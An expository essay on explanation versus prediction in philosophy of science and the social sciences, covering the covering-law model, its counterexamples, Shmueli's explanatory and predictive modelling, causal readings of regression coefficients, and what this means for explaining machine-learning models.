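# Explanation and prediction in the social sciences, and what explainable AI can take from causal accounts of explanation

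## What it means to explain and to predict

Explanation and prediction are two of the main aims of science. Predicting means saying what will be found in a case nobody has examined yet. Explaining means saying why something happened, or why things of its kind tend to happen. The two often go together, as when an astronomer who knows why eclipses occur can also give the date of the next one. They go together much less reliably in the social sciences. A statistical model may forecast which families will fall into debt without including any account of how this happens. A historian may also give a sound explanation of a bank run that no one predicted.

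In the autumn of 1946, the price of cotton in the United States dropped so steeply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago had to stop trading temporarily. That statement describes the event. A broker who had announced the drop the day before would have predicted it, whether from a theory of markets or a hunch. The newspapers tried to explain it by saying that a big speculator in New Orleans had become alarmed at the size of his holdings and begun to sell, and that smaller speculators had panicked and followed him. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, discusses this episode, and the paper framed most later philosophy of scientific explanation.

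A description can be accurate without being an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which may describe a species accurately but not explain why it looks or behaves as it does.

Philosophers call the thing someone wants explained the explanandum, and whatever someone offers to explain it the explanans. In the cotton case, the drop in price is the explanandum and the story about the speculators is the explanans. People ask "why?" to request an explanans, but a sceptic might also ask it to demand grounds for believing that the price had dropped at all. A copy of the day's price list would satisfy him, though it wouldn't explain the drop. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) distinguishes this request for evidence from the request for an explanation.

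Suppose telephone traffic between brokers' offices rises before most sharp falls in price. Traffic and price are then correlated, meaning that they vary together and knowing one improves a guess about the other. That is enough for a forecaster, but someone who hopes to prevent crashes needs to know what would happen under an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and letting the rest of the system respond. If the exchange cut the telephone lines and the panic spread anyway by word of mouth, the correlation would have been a poor guide to policy. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different, for instance that the price would have held if the New Orleans speculator had kept his cotton. The newspapers' explanation seems to commit them to something like that counterfactual, while a forecaster need not take a position on it.

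### Explanation as deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim wanted to know what form a complete answer to a why-question takes. Their first example is a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The column dips before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury, so the level sinks; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does, and the level climbs. This account contains particular facts (the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and it is now in hot water) and general laws (how glass and mercury expand, how poorly glass conducts heat). Together they entail that the column will dip and then rise. With C for the statements of particular fact, L for the laws and E for the explanandum, the pattern is:

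C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ
therefore E

Later writers call this the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek word for law, or the covering-law model, because the explanation brings the event under a law. The model has four conditions. E must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include a general law that the derivation needs. They must have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test them. And they must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring strong evidence instead of truth, but decided against it because an account overturned by later findings would then have been a correct explanation until it was overturned. They thought it more natural to say that it had never been correct, even if it had once been reasonable to believe.

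Whether a deduction explains its conclusion depends largely on whether the generalisation it uses is a law. Suppose every member of a school board happens to be bald. We can deduce that a man on the board is bald, but nobody would say that his membership is the reason. Wesley Salmon's *The First Decade (1948-57)*, a chapter of his history of the subject, makes the same point with the apples in his refrigerator. Even if they are all yellow, a red apple would not turn yellow if he put it in with them. Unlike an accidental generalisation, a law supports counterfactuals of this kind, such as the claim that this salt would dissolve if someone placed it in water. But the usual way to find out whether a statement supports counterfactuals is to ask whether it is a law, which makes the test circular, and Salmon found no agreed solution.

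This matters in the social sciences because economists rely on principles such as the transitivity of preferences (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), which fail many of the usual tests for a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about whether such principles are laws. Hempel and Oppenheim faced this problem in their own cotton example. The newspapers' explanation needs some version of the law of supply and demand, plus regularities in how people act when they try to protect their money. They conceded that nobody could yet state these precisely, and classed the explanation as incomplete.

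Michael Scriven, an early critic of the model, thought that explanations like this one were complete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* retells his example: someone reaching for a dictionary knocks the table with a knee and tips ink over the carpet. Scriven held that this person can explain the stain completely without citing any law. Hempel answered that anyone who says "because" here tacitly claims that some law connects the knock with the stain, even if they cannot state it, much as a carpenter may judge the area of a circle well without knowing how mathematicians define it. He has a point, since without any general connection there would be only a sequence of events. But on his view most explanations in social science rest on laws that nobody has written down, and it is hard to see how anyone would check that those laws are true.

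Hempel and Oppenheim also concluded from their schema that explanation and prediction have the same logic and differ only in what people know at the time. If E has already happened and someone then supplies the facts and laws, the argument is an explanation. If someone has the facts and laws first and derives E before it happens, the same argument is a prediction. On this view, an explanation is not fully adequate unless its explanans could have been used to predict the event before it happened. Many everyday explanations fall short of that standard. "The car turned over because a tyre burst at high speed" would not have let anyone forecast the accident, because it states no law and leaves out most of the conditions that mattered. The statistician Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) traces the later habit of conflating explanation and prediction to Hempel and Oppenheim in particular.

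### Where the symmetry fails

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel splits the claim in two. He defends the thesis that every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction, but concedes that the converse, that every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation, is open to question.

The converse, that every adequate prediction is also an explanation, is easier to refute. A sailor can predict a storm from a sharp fall in a barometer's reading. Suppose that a storm always follows such a fall. The reading and this rule then entail the storm, as the schema requires, but the reading does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Forcing the needle down would not change the weather. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, gives a historical example. Long before Newton, mariners could forecast the tides from the position and phase of the moon, but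 they had no explanation of the tides until Newton supplied the causal connection.

Hempel replied to cases of this sort with the example of Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear before the other symptoms of measles and so predict them. He suggested that if the spots do not seem to explain the fever, this may be because no true law links the two, since a local inoculation with a little of the virus might produce the spots without the full disease. The forecast would still be reliable in practice, but it would not meet the conditions for an explanation.

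This does not help with the flagpole example, which Glymour's *Two Flagpoles are More Paradoxical than One* credits to Sylvain Bromberger. A pole of height h stands on level ground with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ, and this derivation explains the shadow's length. The same law also gives h = s tan θ, so one can deduce the pole's height from its shadow, but hardly anyone would accept that the shadow explains the height. The law is not in doubt in either derivation. The derivations differ because the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse, and the logical form of the argument does not capture that difference.

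Some philosophers have resisted the example. In *Pragmatics of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) tells of a guest who learns that a tower is so tall because its builder vowed that every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. In this story the shadow does seem to explain the height. One can doubt how much this shows, though, because the builder's wish for the shadow made him build high, and that wish came before the tower.

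Derivations can also include facts that make no difference to the outcome. Salmon describes a man who regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so it follows that he will not. The premises are true and the prediction is reliable, but he would not have become pregnant without the pills either.

The other half of the symmetry claim, that whatever explains an event could have predicted it, has held up better, at least in theory. In a deductive explanation the premises entail the event, so anyone who had them beforehand could have derived it. The claim is harder to defend when the laws are statistical. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, develops in only about a quarter of people whose earlier infection went untreated, and in nobody else. When a patient develops it, the untreated infection seems to explain why. Yet a doctor who knew about the infection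 should have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis. Hempel denied that the infection alone explains the disease, since nobody explains a man's winning the Irish sweepstakes by pointing out that he had bought a ticket. Salmon still thinks the case counts against any version of the claim that covers statistical explanation. Hempel's position certainly has a serious drawback, because he required a statistical explanation to make its event probable. Decades of heavy smoking do not make lung cancer probable for any one smoker, so, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a law about smoking could not explain a smoker's cancer. The same requirement would rule out much of what social scientists offer as explanation.

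Other explanations depend on hindsight. Scriven gave the example of a man who kills his unfaithful wife, which investigators attribute to jealousy. His friends may have known that he was jealous, but only the killing showed that he was jealous enough to kill. In a similar example, a bridge collapses, and engineers rule out an excessive load and external damage, find evidence of metal fatigue and conclude that fatigue caused the collapse. Before the collapse, they had no way to tell that the fatigue had gone so far. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing, because the event itself is an indispensable part of the evidence for its explanans. He didn't think they threatened his thesis, which was only that the explanans would have allowed a prediction if someone had known it in time. What prevented them from knowing it may have been a temporary limit of technology. This seems right as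 a point of logic, but the thesis in that form can be true whether or not anyone could in fact have forecast the event. For example, one may correctly explain the cotton panic by the traders' nerves and still have had no way, a week earlier, to measure whether they were nervous enough.

Uncertainty about what explanations are for lies behind much of this. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, noticed that Hempel's 1965 essay begins by treating an explanation as an argument that the event was to be expected, and ends by treating it as a way of showing how events fit into a network of laws. A lawful but improbable event, such as a spontaneous radioactive decay, fits into the network even though it was not to be expected. Salmon chose the second idea and made causes central to it, and David Lewis would also deny that an explanation has to be a derivation from laws.

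### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Machine learning has given the old dispute practical importance. A trained model is, at its simplest, a formula with adjustable numbers, perhaps three in a small model and many billions in a large language model. A training procedure runs the formula on many past cases, compares its outputs with the known outcomes, and gradually adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. Users then apply the formula to new cases. This basic procedure doesn't distinguish causes from mere indicators, since any correlation that reduces the error will do. *Theory In, Theory Out* (2020) notes that machine-learning research has traditionally aimed at predictive performance, and that the first table of results in a paper often reports how well the model forecasts against some baselines. Such forecasts can succeed without explaining anything, and the people affected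 by the results still ask for explanations.

Someone who asks for an explanation may be asking "Why did the model output this?", which is about a computation, or "Why does this happen in the world?", which is about borrowers, patients or voters. *Theory In, Theory Out* makes a related distinction between why a model learned a certain relationship and what its users have learned from it about the social world. *Modeling Social Systems* (2025) warns that a model's usefulness depends less on realism than on clarity of aim. The same applies to explanations, because a good answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to the other.

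Take an invented lender whose model gives every applicant a score:

score = 10I + 5S − 20M

Here I is income in tens of thousands of pounds, S is savings in thousands of pounds and M is the number of missed payments. The model approves applications that score 40 or more. Ana and Ben each earn £30,000 and have £2,000 in savings. Ana has missed one payment and Ben has missed none.

| Applicant | I | S | M | Score | Model's output |
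|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 1 | 30 + 10 − 20 = 20 | Refuse |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 0 | 30 + 10 − 0 = 40 | Approve |

The covering-law schema fits well when we ask why the model refused Ana. The formula and the threshold stand in for the laws, and Ana's three figures are the particular facts. The refusal follows by arithmetic, so anyone with the same information could have predicted it. But the flagpole problem arises here too. We can work out from Ana's score, income and savings that she missed one payment, but the score does not explain why she missed it.

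The formula does not show why borrowers with missed payments might default more often. Perhaps a missed payment brings fees that push people further into debt. Or perhaps losing a job leads people to miss a payment and later default, in which case the missed payment is a sign of the coming default but not a cause. If the lender had fitted the weight of −20 to past repayment records, either explanation could account for it, and the forecasts could be equally good. A lender thinking of waiving late fees to reduce defaults would need to know which explanation was right. Ana could get an exact account of her refusal without anyone knowing which was right.

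## How explanatory and predictive modelling differ in practice

A lender who wants to predict which applicants will default and a lender who wants to reduce defaults could start from the same repayment records. Both might fit a regression to them, a formula like the one for Ana's score, with a weight, or coefficient, for each input. *To Explain or to Predict?* covers the work before and after that step, from collecting the data to publishing the conclusions. Shmueli claims that the two aims call for different choices at almost every stage, so researchers have to settle their aim before they begin.

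In "To Explain or to Predict?", Galit Shmueli defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as using any model or algorithm to forecast new observations. She sets aside descriptive modelling, which only summarises the patterns in a dataset.

### Constructs and measured variables

Many theories in the social sciences concern things nobody can measure directly, such as trust, poverty or well-being. Shmueli calls these constructs. One of her examples is a 2003 study of why people shop online, by Gefen, Karahanna and Straub. According to their theory, people are more willing to use a shopping site if they find it useful and easy to use, and ease of use also makes a site seem more useful. Before running any statistics, the researchers had to choose measurements to stand for usefulness and ease of use, and justify those choices with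 earlier work.

In Shmueli's notation, a theory is the claim that a construct 𝒳 causes a construct 𝒴 through some function ℱ. The analyst has only measured variables X and Y and a statistical model f, with E(Y) = f(X), where E(Y) is the expected, or average, value of Y. Someone testing the theory wants f to match ℱ and uses the data for that purpose. A forecaster uses f as a tool for predicting Y accurately in new cases, and may have no ℱ in mind. Shmueli attributes the difference between explaining and predicting to this gap between constructs and measurements. That can't be the whole reason, because a perfectly accurate barometer would still forecast a storm without explaining it. But the gap does account for much of what researchers do differently, which she describes as four contrasts.

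The choice of variables depends on whether a model is meant to capture causation or association. To test a causal claim, a researcher must know each variable's causal role, for instance whether it is a common cause of the supposed cause and effect or a step on the way from one to the other. A forecaster can ignore these roles and choose variables by how strongly they are associated with the outcome and how good the data on them are.

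The two kinds of modelling also differ in how they use theory and data. An explanatory modeller builds f from the theory, so that each coefficient corresponds to part of the theory, whereas a forecaster often lets the data determine f and accepts a formula that nobody can interpret. Gaps in the data can also help a forecaster. Missing entries in a firm's accounts, for example, may help predict fraud, though they are a nuisance to someone estimating an effect.

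Explanatory work is retrospective because it tests hypotheses researchers already hold, while prediction is prospective and can use only the information available when the forecast is due. The qualities of the barrel may help explain why a wine turned out well, but they cannot help someone forecast its quality while the grapes are on the vine. Similarly, today's oil price may explain today's air fares, but anyone using next month's oil price to forecast next month's fares would have to forecast the oil price too.

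The last difference is in how explanatory modellers and forecasters trade off two sources of error, bias and variance. Explaining this takes some algebra, which is easier to follow after a concrete study.

### An auction study under each aim

Lucking-Reiley and colleagues (2007) collected 461 eBay auctions of coins to find out what determines the final price. Shmueli uses their study to show the explanatory approach. One of their four regressions was:

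log(Price) = β₀ + β₁ log(BookValue) + β₂ log(MinBid) + β₃ Reserve + β₄ NumDays + β₅ PosRating + β₆ NegRating + ε

BookValue is the coin's catalogue value, MinBid is the opening bid, Reserve shows whether the seller set a secret minimum price, and NumDays is the length of the auction. The two ratings are the numbers of positive and negative reviews the seller has received, and ε stands for everything else that affects the price.

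The formula leaves out the number of bidders, although more bidders probably push the price up. The researchers excluded it because people decide whether to bid partly in response to the auction's other features, so the number of bidders is itself a result of the process under study. They also worried that leaving out a listing's attractiveness might distort the other coefficients, but they had no way to measure the quality of its photographs and description.

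A forecaster working before the auction opens would omit the number of bidders too, but only because nobody knows it yet. Halfway through the auction, the number of bids so far is a useful predictor, and the full history of bids and prices up to that point is an even better one.

The researchers needed a method whose coefficients they could interpret, so they used a form of regression that allows for auctions in which nobody bid. The forecasting studies Shmueli describes, several of them her own, use more flexible methods, such as neural networks or k-nearest neighbours. The k-nearest neighbours method bases each forecast on the most similar past auctions.

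Lucking-Reiley and colleagues judged their models by R², the share of the variation in price that a model accounts for, calculated on the same auctions they had used to fit it. They checked whether the effect of auction length held when they measured length differently, and they kept variables that were part of the theory even when the coefficients were not statistically significant. Forecasters instead fit a model on some of the auctions and measure its errors on the rest.

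The two kinds of study also publish different conclusions. The explanatory study concluded that sellers who run longer auctions get higher prices on average, and that a seller's ratings affect the price. That may be true, but sellers who choose long auctions may also take better photographs, which the researchers had already said they couldn't measure. A forecasting study reports the size of its errors and compares them with those of rival models. It can't establish causes, but it may suggest where to look for them. For instance, some models seem to pick up competition between bidders, which nobody measures directly.

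The Netflix Prize is a case where only forecasts mattered. In 2006 the company published a large set of customers' film ratings and offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict further ratings at least 10 per cent more accurately than its own system. A team from AT&T's research laboratory won two interim prizes and later became part of the winning group. The team found it useful to know which films a customer had chosen to rate, regardless of the ratings given, but adding information about actors and directors did not improve its best models. This does not show that people ignore the cast when choosing films, because the pattern of ratings may already have contained most of what the cast list could add to a forecast.

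### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose that the outcome follows Y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true relationship and ε is random noise with an average of zero. An analyst fits a model to a sample and gets an estimate f̂. With another sample, f̂ would come out somewhat differently. For a new case with inputs x, the expected prediction error is the average of the squared gap between Y and f̂(x). Colbaugh, Glass and Johnson (2013), in *Predictive Non-Equilibrium Social Science*, derive its parts in two steps. The first adds and subtracts f(x) inside the square:

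E(Y − f̂(x))² = E(ε²) + E(f(x) − f̂(x))²

A cross term drops out because the noise in the new case averages zero and has nothing to do with the sample. The second step adds and subtracts E(f̂(x)), the average forecast over all the samples the analyst might have drawn:

E(f(x) − f̂(x))² = (f(x) − E(f̂(x)))² + E(f̂(x) − E(f̂(x)))²

The expected prediction error is noise + bias² + variance. The noise would remain even if the analyst had the right formula and knew its coefficients exactly. Bias is the error that comes from using the wrong formula, and averaging over many samples does not remove it. Variance comes from estimating the formula on one limited sample, and it usually grows with the number of quantities the analyst estimates.

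Someone testing a theory tries mainly to keep bias low, since a biased model misrepresents the theory. A forecaster cares only about total prediction error, and will accept some bias if that reduces variance by more. Several common forecasting techniques deliberately add bias to reduce variance. Ridge regression, for example, does so by shrinking the coefficients towards zero.

Colbaugh and colleagues show the trade-off with a spam filter. They took 3,000 legitimate emails and 3,000 spam messages, recorded how often each of about 10,000 words appeared, and compressed these counts into a smaller number of patterns. Using more patterns always reproduced the emails more closely, but the filter was most accurate with about 25, and its accuracy fell steadily beyond that. They call the versions with more patterns better explanatory models. This is a loose use of "explanatory", since reproducing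 word counts closely does not explain why anyone sends spam. The experiment shows that a more detailed model can predict less accurately, but the algebra is better evidence that this can happen with a causal model.

### When a causally incomplete model predicts better

Assume that a regression contains all the right causes with the right form, and that an analyst drops q of them. *To Explain or to Predict?* reports a result from Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007) which says that the shorter model has the lower expected prediction error when:

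qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

On the left, σ² is the variance of the noise. Each coefficient the analyst doesn't have to estimate reduces the variance of the predictions, summed over the whole sample, by σ², so dropping q predictors reduces it by qσ².

On the right, X₂ is a table with a row for each case in the sample and a column for each omitted predictor, and β₂ lists those predictors' true coefficients, so X₂β₂ is what the omitted predictors contribute to each outcome. H₁ is a matrix that replaces any column of numbers with its best linear forecast from the retained predictors, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a column unchanged. Applying I − H₁ to X₂β₂ therefore gives the part of the contribution that the retained predictors cannot reproduce. The primes mark transposes, which here square each entry of that part and add up the squares over the sample, giving the squared bias that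 the omission causes.

In an example with one retained and one omitted predictor, each has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The omitted predictor has a true coefficient of 0.3, and σ² is 4. The retained predictor accounts for 0.9² = 0.81 of the omitted predictor's variance, leaving 0.19. For a sample of n cases, the right side is therefore about n × 0.19 × 0.3², or 0.0171n, while the left side is 4 whatever the sample size. Dividing each side by n gives the error per case, assuming no constant term is estimated.

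| Sample size | Variance saved | Squared bias added | Error per case, full model | Error per case, shorter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0.855 | 4.160 | 4.097 |
| 500 | 4 | 8.55 | 4.016 | 4.025 |

The shorter model predicts better with 50 cases, although it leaves out a real cause. The full model overtakes it at about 234 cases and predicts better with 500. The differences are small in both rows because nearly all the error is noise.

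A shorter model is likely to predict better when the left side of the inequality is large and the right side is small. Noisy data raise the left side. The right side is lower when the omitted coefficients are small, when the omitted predictors vary little or correlate strongly with the retained ones, or when the sample is small.

However, the shorter model gives a poor account of causes. The retained predictor's coefficient absorbs part of the omitted predictor's effect, so it comes out too high by 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 on average. If its true value were 0.5, the shorter model's estimate would be about 0.77, and more data would not correct this. With 50 cases, the full model is not much use for explanation either. Its estimate of the same coefficient is right on average, but the standard error, about 0.65, is larger than the coefficient itself.

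Even with very large samples, where reducing variance hardly matters, explanatory and predictive models can differ because a forecaster can still use predictors that don't cause the outcome, such as a barometer reading in a weather forecast.

### The case for taking prediction seriously

Proper tests of prediction were rare in information systems, the field Shmueli knew best. She and Otto Koppius searched the 1,072 papers published in the field's two leading journals between 1990 and 2006. They found only 52 empirical papers that made claims about prediction, and only seven of those carried out proper predictive modelling or testing. The count covers one field and is now old, but Shmueli gives examples of the same confusion elsewhere. In one, ecologists set out to measure how well they could predict communities of forest beetles, but their evidence was an R² from the data they had used to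 fit the model.

Shmueli thinks that prediction has a scientific use as well as a practical one. Testing predictions on new data shows how far a theory is from the facts, lets researchers compare rival theories, and may reveal patterns missing from existing theories. She treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two dimensions, says every model has some of each, and wants researchers to report both. A theory can remain useful for prediction after it fails as an explanation. Sailors, for example, kept navigating by Ptolemy's astronomy long after astronomers had shown it to be wrong.

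In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures among people who draw conclusions from data. People in the first assume that a random process of a stated form, such as a linear equation plus noise, produced the data, and they draw their conclusions from the estimated equation. People in the second treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that forecasts well. Breiman accused statisticians of relying almost entirely on assumed equations, and advised them to seek accuracy first and then try to understand why the algorithm works. However, in *On the Uses and Abuses of Regression Models*, Carlin and Moreno-Betancur (2025) cite evidence that machine learning may offer no substantial advantage over regression in typical clinical forecasting, though they accept that this may not hold for problems with very many variables.

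Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall made a similar argument about psychology in 2017. They argued that the field's heavy focus on explaining behaviour had produced elaborate theories with little demonstrated ability to predict it, and they recommended machine-learning habits such as testing every model on new data. Scholz and Bürkner (2022) summarise the reasoning behind such proposals in *Prediction Can Be Safely Used as a Proxy for Explanation*: a model that predicts badly is more likely to have missed or misrepresented something important in the process it describes. Poor prediction is therefore a good reason to distrust an explanation, but accurate prediction is a weaker reason to trust one, because a model can also predict well by relying on correlations that aren't causal.

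Psychologists do not always use "predict" to mean "forecast". *The Taboo Against Explicit Causal Inference in Nonexperimental Psychology* examines a study that followed 1,000 children from birth to the age of 32 and reported that self-control in childhood "predicts" later health, wealth and criminal offending. The study's abstract begins with large programmes to improve self-control. Such programmes would improve these outcomes only if self-control causes them, so the study's question seems to be causal, even though its title uses the word "predicts".

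For some decisions, a forecast is enough. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors called these "prediction policy problems" in 2015. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, since the umbrella doesn't affect the weather, whereas someone considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. One of their real cases was hip and knee replacement. Patients who will die within months of the operation go through a painful recovery for little benefit, so a forecast of who will die soon can help decide whether to operate, even if it doesn't explain the deaths.

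The lender's choice of whom to lend to is largely a prediction problem, while waiving late fees to reduce defaults is closer to a causal one. But even choosing borrowers depends on a forecast that holds for the people concerned. The lender's records show repayment only for applicants it approved, and people like Ana may be scarce among them.

### What a regression coefficient can mean

Shmueli accepted that social scientists usually test causal theories with regressions on observational data, meaning data from situations that no experimenter controlled. She wrote that they justify this by saying that the theory supplies the causality. In a 2025 article, the biostatisticians John Carlin and Margarita Moreno-Betancur criticise her discussion of causal modelling for not starting with an explicit definition of the quantity a researcher wants to know.

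Carlin and Moreno-Betancur criticise what they call the true model myth, the belief that an analyst's job is to find the formula that generated the data and then draw conclusions from its coefficients. They illustrate it with an early study in which Carlin and his colleagues analysed questionnaires about 8,585 seven-year-olds in Tasmania, used a selection procedure to choose among possible risk factors for asthma, and concluded that several allergic conditions were "independent risk factors". Carlin and Moreno-Betancur now say it is unclear what this meant. The study seems to have had a causal purpose, to find ways of preventing asthma, but nobody had said which change to which factor the coefficients were supposed to describe.

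Epidemiologists call a common form of this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, because papers often list all the coefficients of a regression in their second table, as if each one gave the effect of changing that variable. Suppose that the lender had fitted Ana's formula, 10I + 5S − 20M, to past repayments. The weight of 10 on income describes how repayment differs with income among people with equal savings and equal numbers of missed payments. If a higher income helps people save, and savings help them repay, this weight leaves out the part of a pay rise's effect that comes through savings. An analyst would have to take savings out of the formula to estimate the whole effect of income, but keep income in to estimate the effect of savings. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur hold that there are no reasonable assumptions under which all the coefficients of one regression give the causal effects of their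 variables.

They allow a causal reading of a single coefficient if the researcher gets there in the right order. The researcher first defines the effect, for example as the difference between the average outcome if everyone received a treatment and the average if nobody did. It helps to describe the ideal randomised trial that would measure it. The next step is to ask whether the data could stand in for that trial. For this the treatment must be well defined, everyone must have had some chance of either receiving or not receiving it, and the two groups must be comparable once the analyst takes account of confounders, which in the simplest case are common causes of treatment and outcome. Only then does regression come in. With X for the treatment and Z for a confounder, the model

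E(Y | X, Z) = β₀ + β₁X + γZ

gives the average effect of the treatment as β₁, provided that the effect is the same at every value of Z. Nothing in the argument gives γ a causal meaning.

Missed payments may not meet the first of these conditions. The lender could reduce Ana's M to zero by lending her the money for the payment, reminding her of the date, or deleting the record afterwards. These would probably have quite different effects on whether she later defaults, and we can't tell from a coefficient of −20 which of them it describes.

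To see how common such problems are, Carlin and Moreno-Betancur examined 57 papers published in three clinical journals in June 2022. Thirty-six used regression, and Carlin and Moreno-Betancur judged that 25 of these misused it. Ten applied it to vague questions about which risk factors matter. The sample covers only one month, and the judgements are their own. They write about medicine and leave it to others to extend the work to other fields.

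Shmueli, who works in management research, took up that extension in a commentary, *To Explain, to Predict, or to Describe* (2025). She strongly supports their main point, that the type of question should drive the modelling. She also suggests other ways to identify the type, such as asking what action will follow from the results and whether it concerns individuals or a collective.

The remaining disagreement is partly about description. Shmueli's commentary includes descriptive regression, which keeps only statistically significant variables. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur, who want to classify research questions rather than regressions, object in *Rejoinder to Commentaries on: On the Uses and Abuses of Regression Models* (2025) that people will inevitably read the coefficients of such a regression causally, and that the variables it keeps depend heavily on sample size.

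They also disagree about "why" questions. Shmueli distinguishes causal description, which asks what effect something has, from causal explanation, which asks why something happens. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur believe that the second lies outside the empirical studies in which statistical methods might help. On their view, the lender can learn from data what would happen to defaults if it waived late fees, but a statistical analysis cannot discover why borrowers default. They seem right that no procedure can extract a list of causes from a dataset by itself. But the answer to the first question can bear on the second. If waiving fees made no difference to defaults, that would count against one explanation of why borrowers default, which is that fees push them into debt.

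A similar problem arises in prediction. Medical researchers often try to identify variables that "independently predict" an outcome, and Carlin (2025), in *"Identifying variables that independently predict…" is not a well-defined research task*, argues that this has no clear meaning. In practice a variable counts as an independent predictor if its coefficient is statistically significant in a regression alongside other variables. But the result changes with the choice of the other variables, the form of the equation and the number of patients, so the term has no definition apart from the method. Carlin would instead compare the accuracy of forecasts made with and without the variable. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* still allows adjusting for other variables when researchers want to know what a new predictor adds to established ones. Both approaches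 are meant to show what the predictor adds, and the dispute is mostly over whether a coefficient can show it. The example with 50 cases supports Carlin, because including a real cause with a coefficient of 0.3 made the forecasts slightly worse.

### When predictive accuracy can stand in for causal accuracy

Researchers who want an explanation nevertheless choose between models by comparing their forecasts, because they can measure forecasting errors but usually can't observe the true causal effect. Scholz and Bürkner tested this practice on simulated data. They had set the true effect themselves, so they could check which models recovered it.

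Their simulations contain a treatment x, an outcome y and four other variables. One causes both x and y, as job loss may cause both missed payments and defaults. A second affects only y, and a third affects only x. The fourth is a common effect of x and y, called a collider. A file at a debt-collection agency might be an example, if both missed payments and defaults make such a file more likely. The best model for estimating the effect of x includes the common cause and the variable that affects only y. Leaving out the common cause or including the collider biases the estimate. Leaving out the variable that affects only y, or including the one that affects only x, makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

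The researchers generated 28,800 datasets of 100 cases each and fitted 60 models to every dataset, for a total of 1,728,000 models. The models used five sets of variables, and those with the same variables differed in statistical form, such as the assumed shape of the random variation in y. The researchers then compared models with the same variables to see whether the ones that forecast better also gave estimates closer to the true effect.

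For the three sets of variables that do not bias the estimate, better forecasts came with smaller errors in the estimated effect. Scholz and Bürkner conclude that prediction can safely stand in for explanation only when the models are consistent enough with the true causal structure. They call this initial evidence, and it comes from one causal diagram and one broad family of regression models.

The condition is hard to meet, because the causal structure has to come from outside the data. Someone who already knows which variables belong in the model can use forecasts to choose its statistical form. Forecasts are a poor guide to choosing the variables themselves, and Scholz and Bürkner left that comparison out partly because counterexamples already existed. Adding a collider can improve the forecast while making the estimated effect worse. If the lender had the debt-collection files, it could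 probably tell more accurately which borrowers had defaulted, but including the files in the model would distort its estimate of the effect of missed payments.

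## What prediction tests reveal about social explanations

Social scientists often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. In *Common sense and sociological explanations*, the sociologist Duncan Watts (2014) argues that many explanations pass this test without identifying a cause, and that researchers should use them to make predictions. He thinks most sociological theories share the common-sense assumption that people's intentions, beliefs, circumstances and opportunities explain what they do. Researchers apply this assumption by imagining themselves in someone else's position. For example, two economists used data to show that some schoolteachers had altered their pupils' test answers, but explained the cheating by considering what a teacher stood to gain and how likely she was to get caught.

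This works well enough with colleagues and relatives, because we know their situations and soon find out when we have misread them. Sociologists apply it to strangers, crowds and distant events, where a mistake can go unnoticed for much longer. When we imagine a situation, we fill in details without realising it, and experiments show that small details can matter. Shoppers bought more German wine when the shop was playing German music, but someone explaining a purchase would probably not think of the music, and nobody has a complete list of what else to consider.

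A further difficulty is that nearly identical groups can behave very differently. In Mark Granovetter's 1978 model, each member of a crowd joins a riot once the number of rioters reaches that person's threshold. In one crowd of 100, one person will riot alone, another will join after one rioter, another after two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon everyone is rioting. If the second person had waited for two rioters, the first would have rioted alone. An observer would probably call one crowd angry and the other calm, although they differ only in one person's threshold.

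Hindsight also affects what researchers try to explain. Nobody at the time could have described the creation of HTML, the language of web pages, as the invention of the World Wide Web, because that description depends on what other people built with HTML over the next twenty years.

Watts therefore asks researchers to test an explanation on cases they did not use to build it. These cases can come from the past, and the prediction can be a probability or a pattern across many cases, so Watts asks for much less than Hempel did. He accepts that accurate prediction does not prove causation. Peter Hedström and Petri Ylikoski, who explain social facts by the mechanisms that produce them, had argued that an explanation need not predict. Watts answers with an example they had praised, the small-world model that he devised with Steven Strogatz. The model implies that a network with some local clustering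 and a few random long-distance links will connect people in surprisingly few steps, which researchers have since confirmed in hundreds of networks. It doesn't predict who knows whom. The two sides seem to disagree here mainly about what to call a prediction.

Turco and Zuckerman (2017), in *Verstehen for Sociology*, raise a more substantial objection. They agree that explanations should predict, but argue that predictions often improve with *Verstehen* (German for "understanding"), Max Weber's term for making sense of an action from the actor's point of view. In one well-known type of experiment, researchers divide people into groups on trivial grounds, such as a preference for Klee or Kandinsky, and find that they favour their own group. Many psychologists attributed this to a bias that had nothing to do with reasoning. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues considered how the situation looked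 to the participants. The groups were almost the only thing they all knew about each other, so each could reasonably expect people to cooperate more within their own group. If this expectation explains the favouritism, it should disappear when people know their own group but membership is not common knowledge, and the experiments found that it did.
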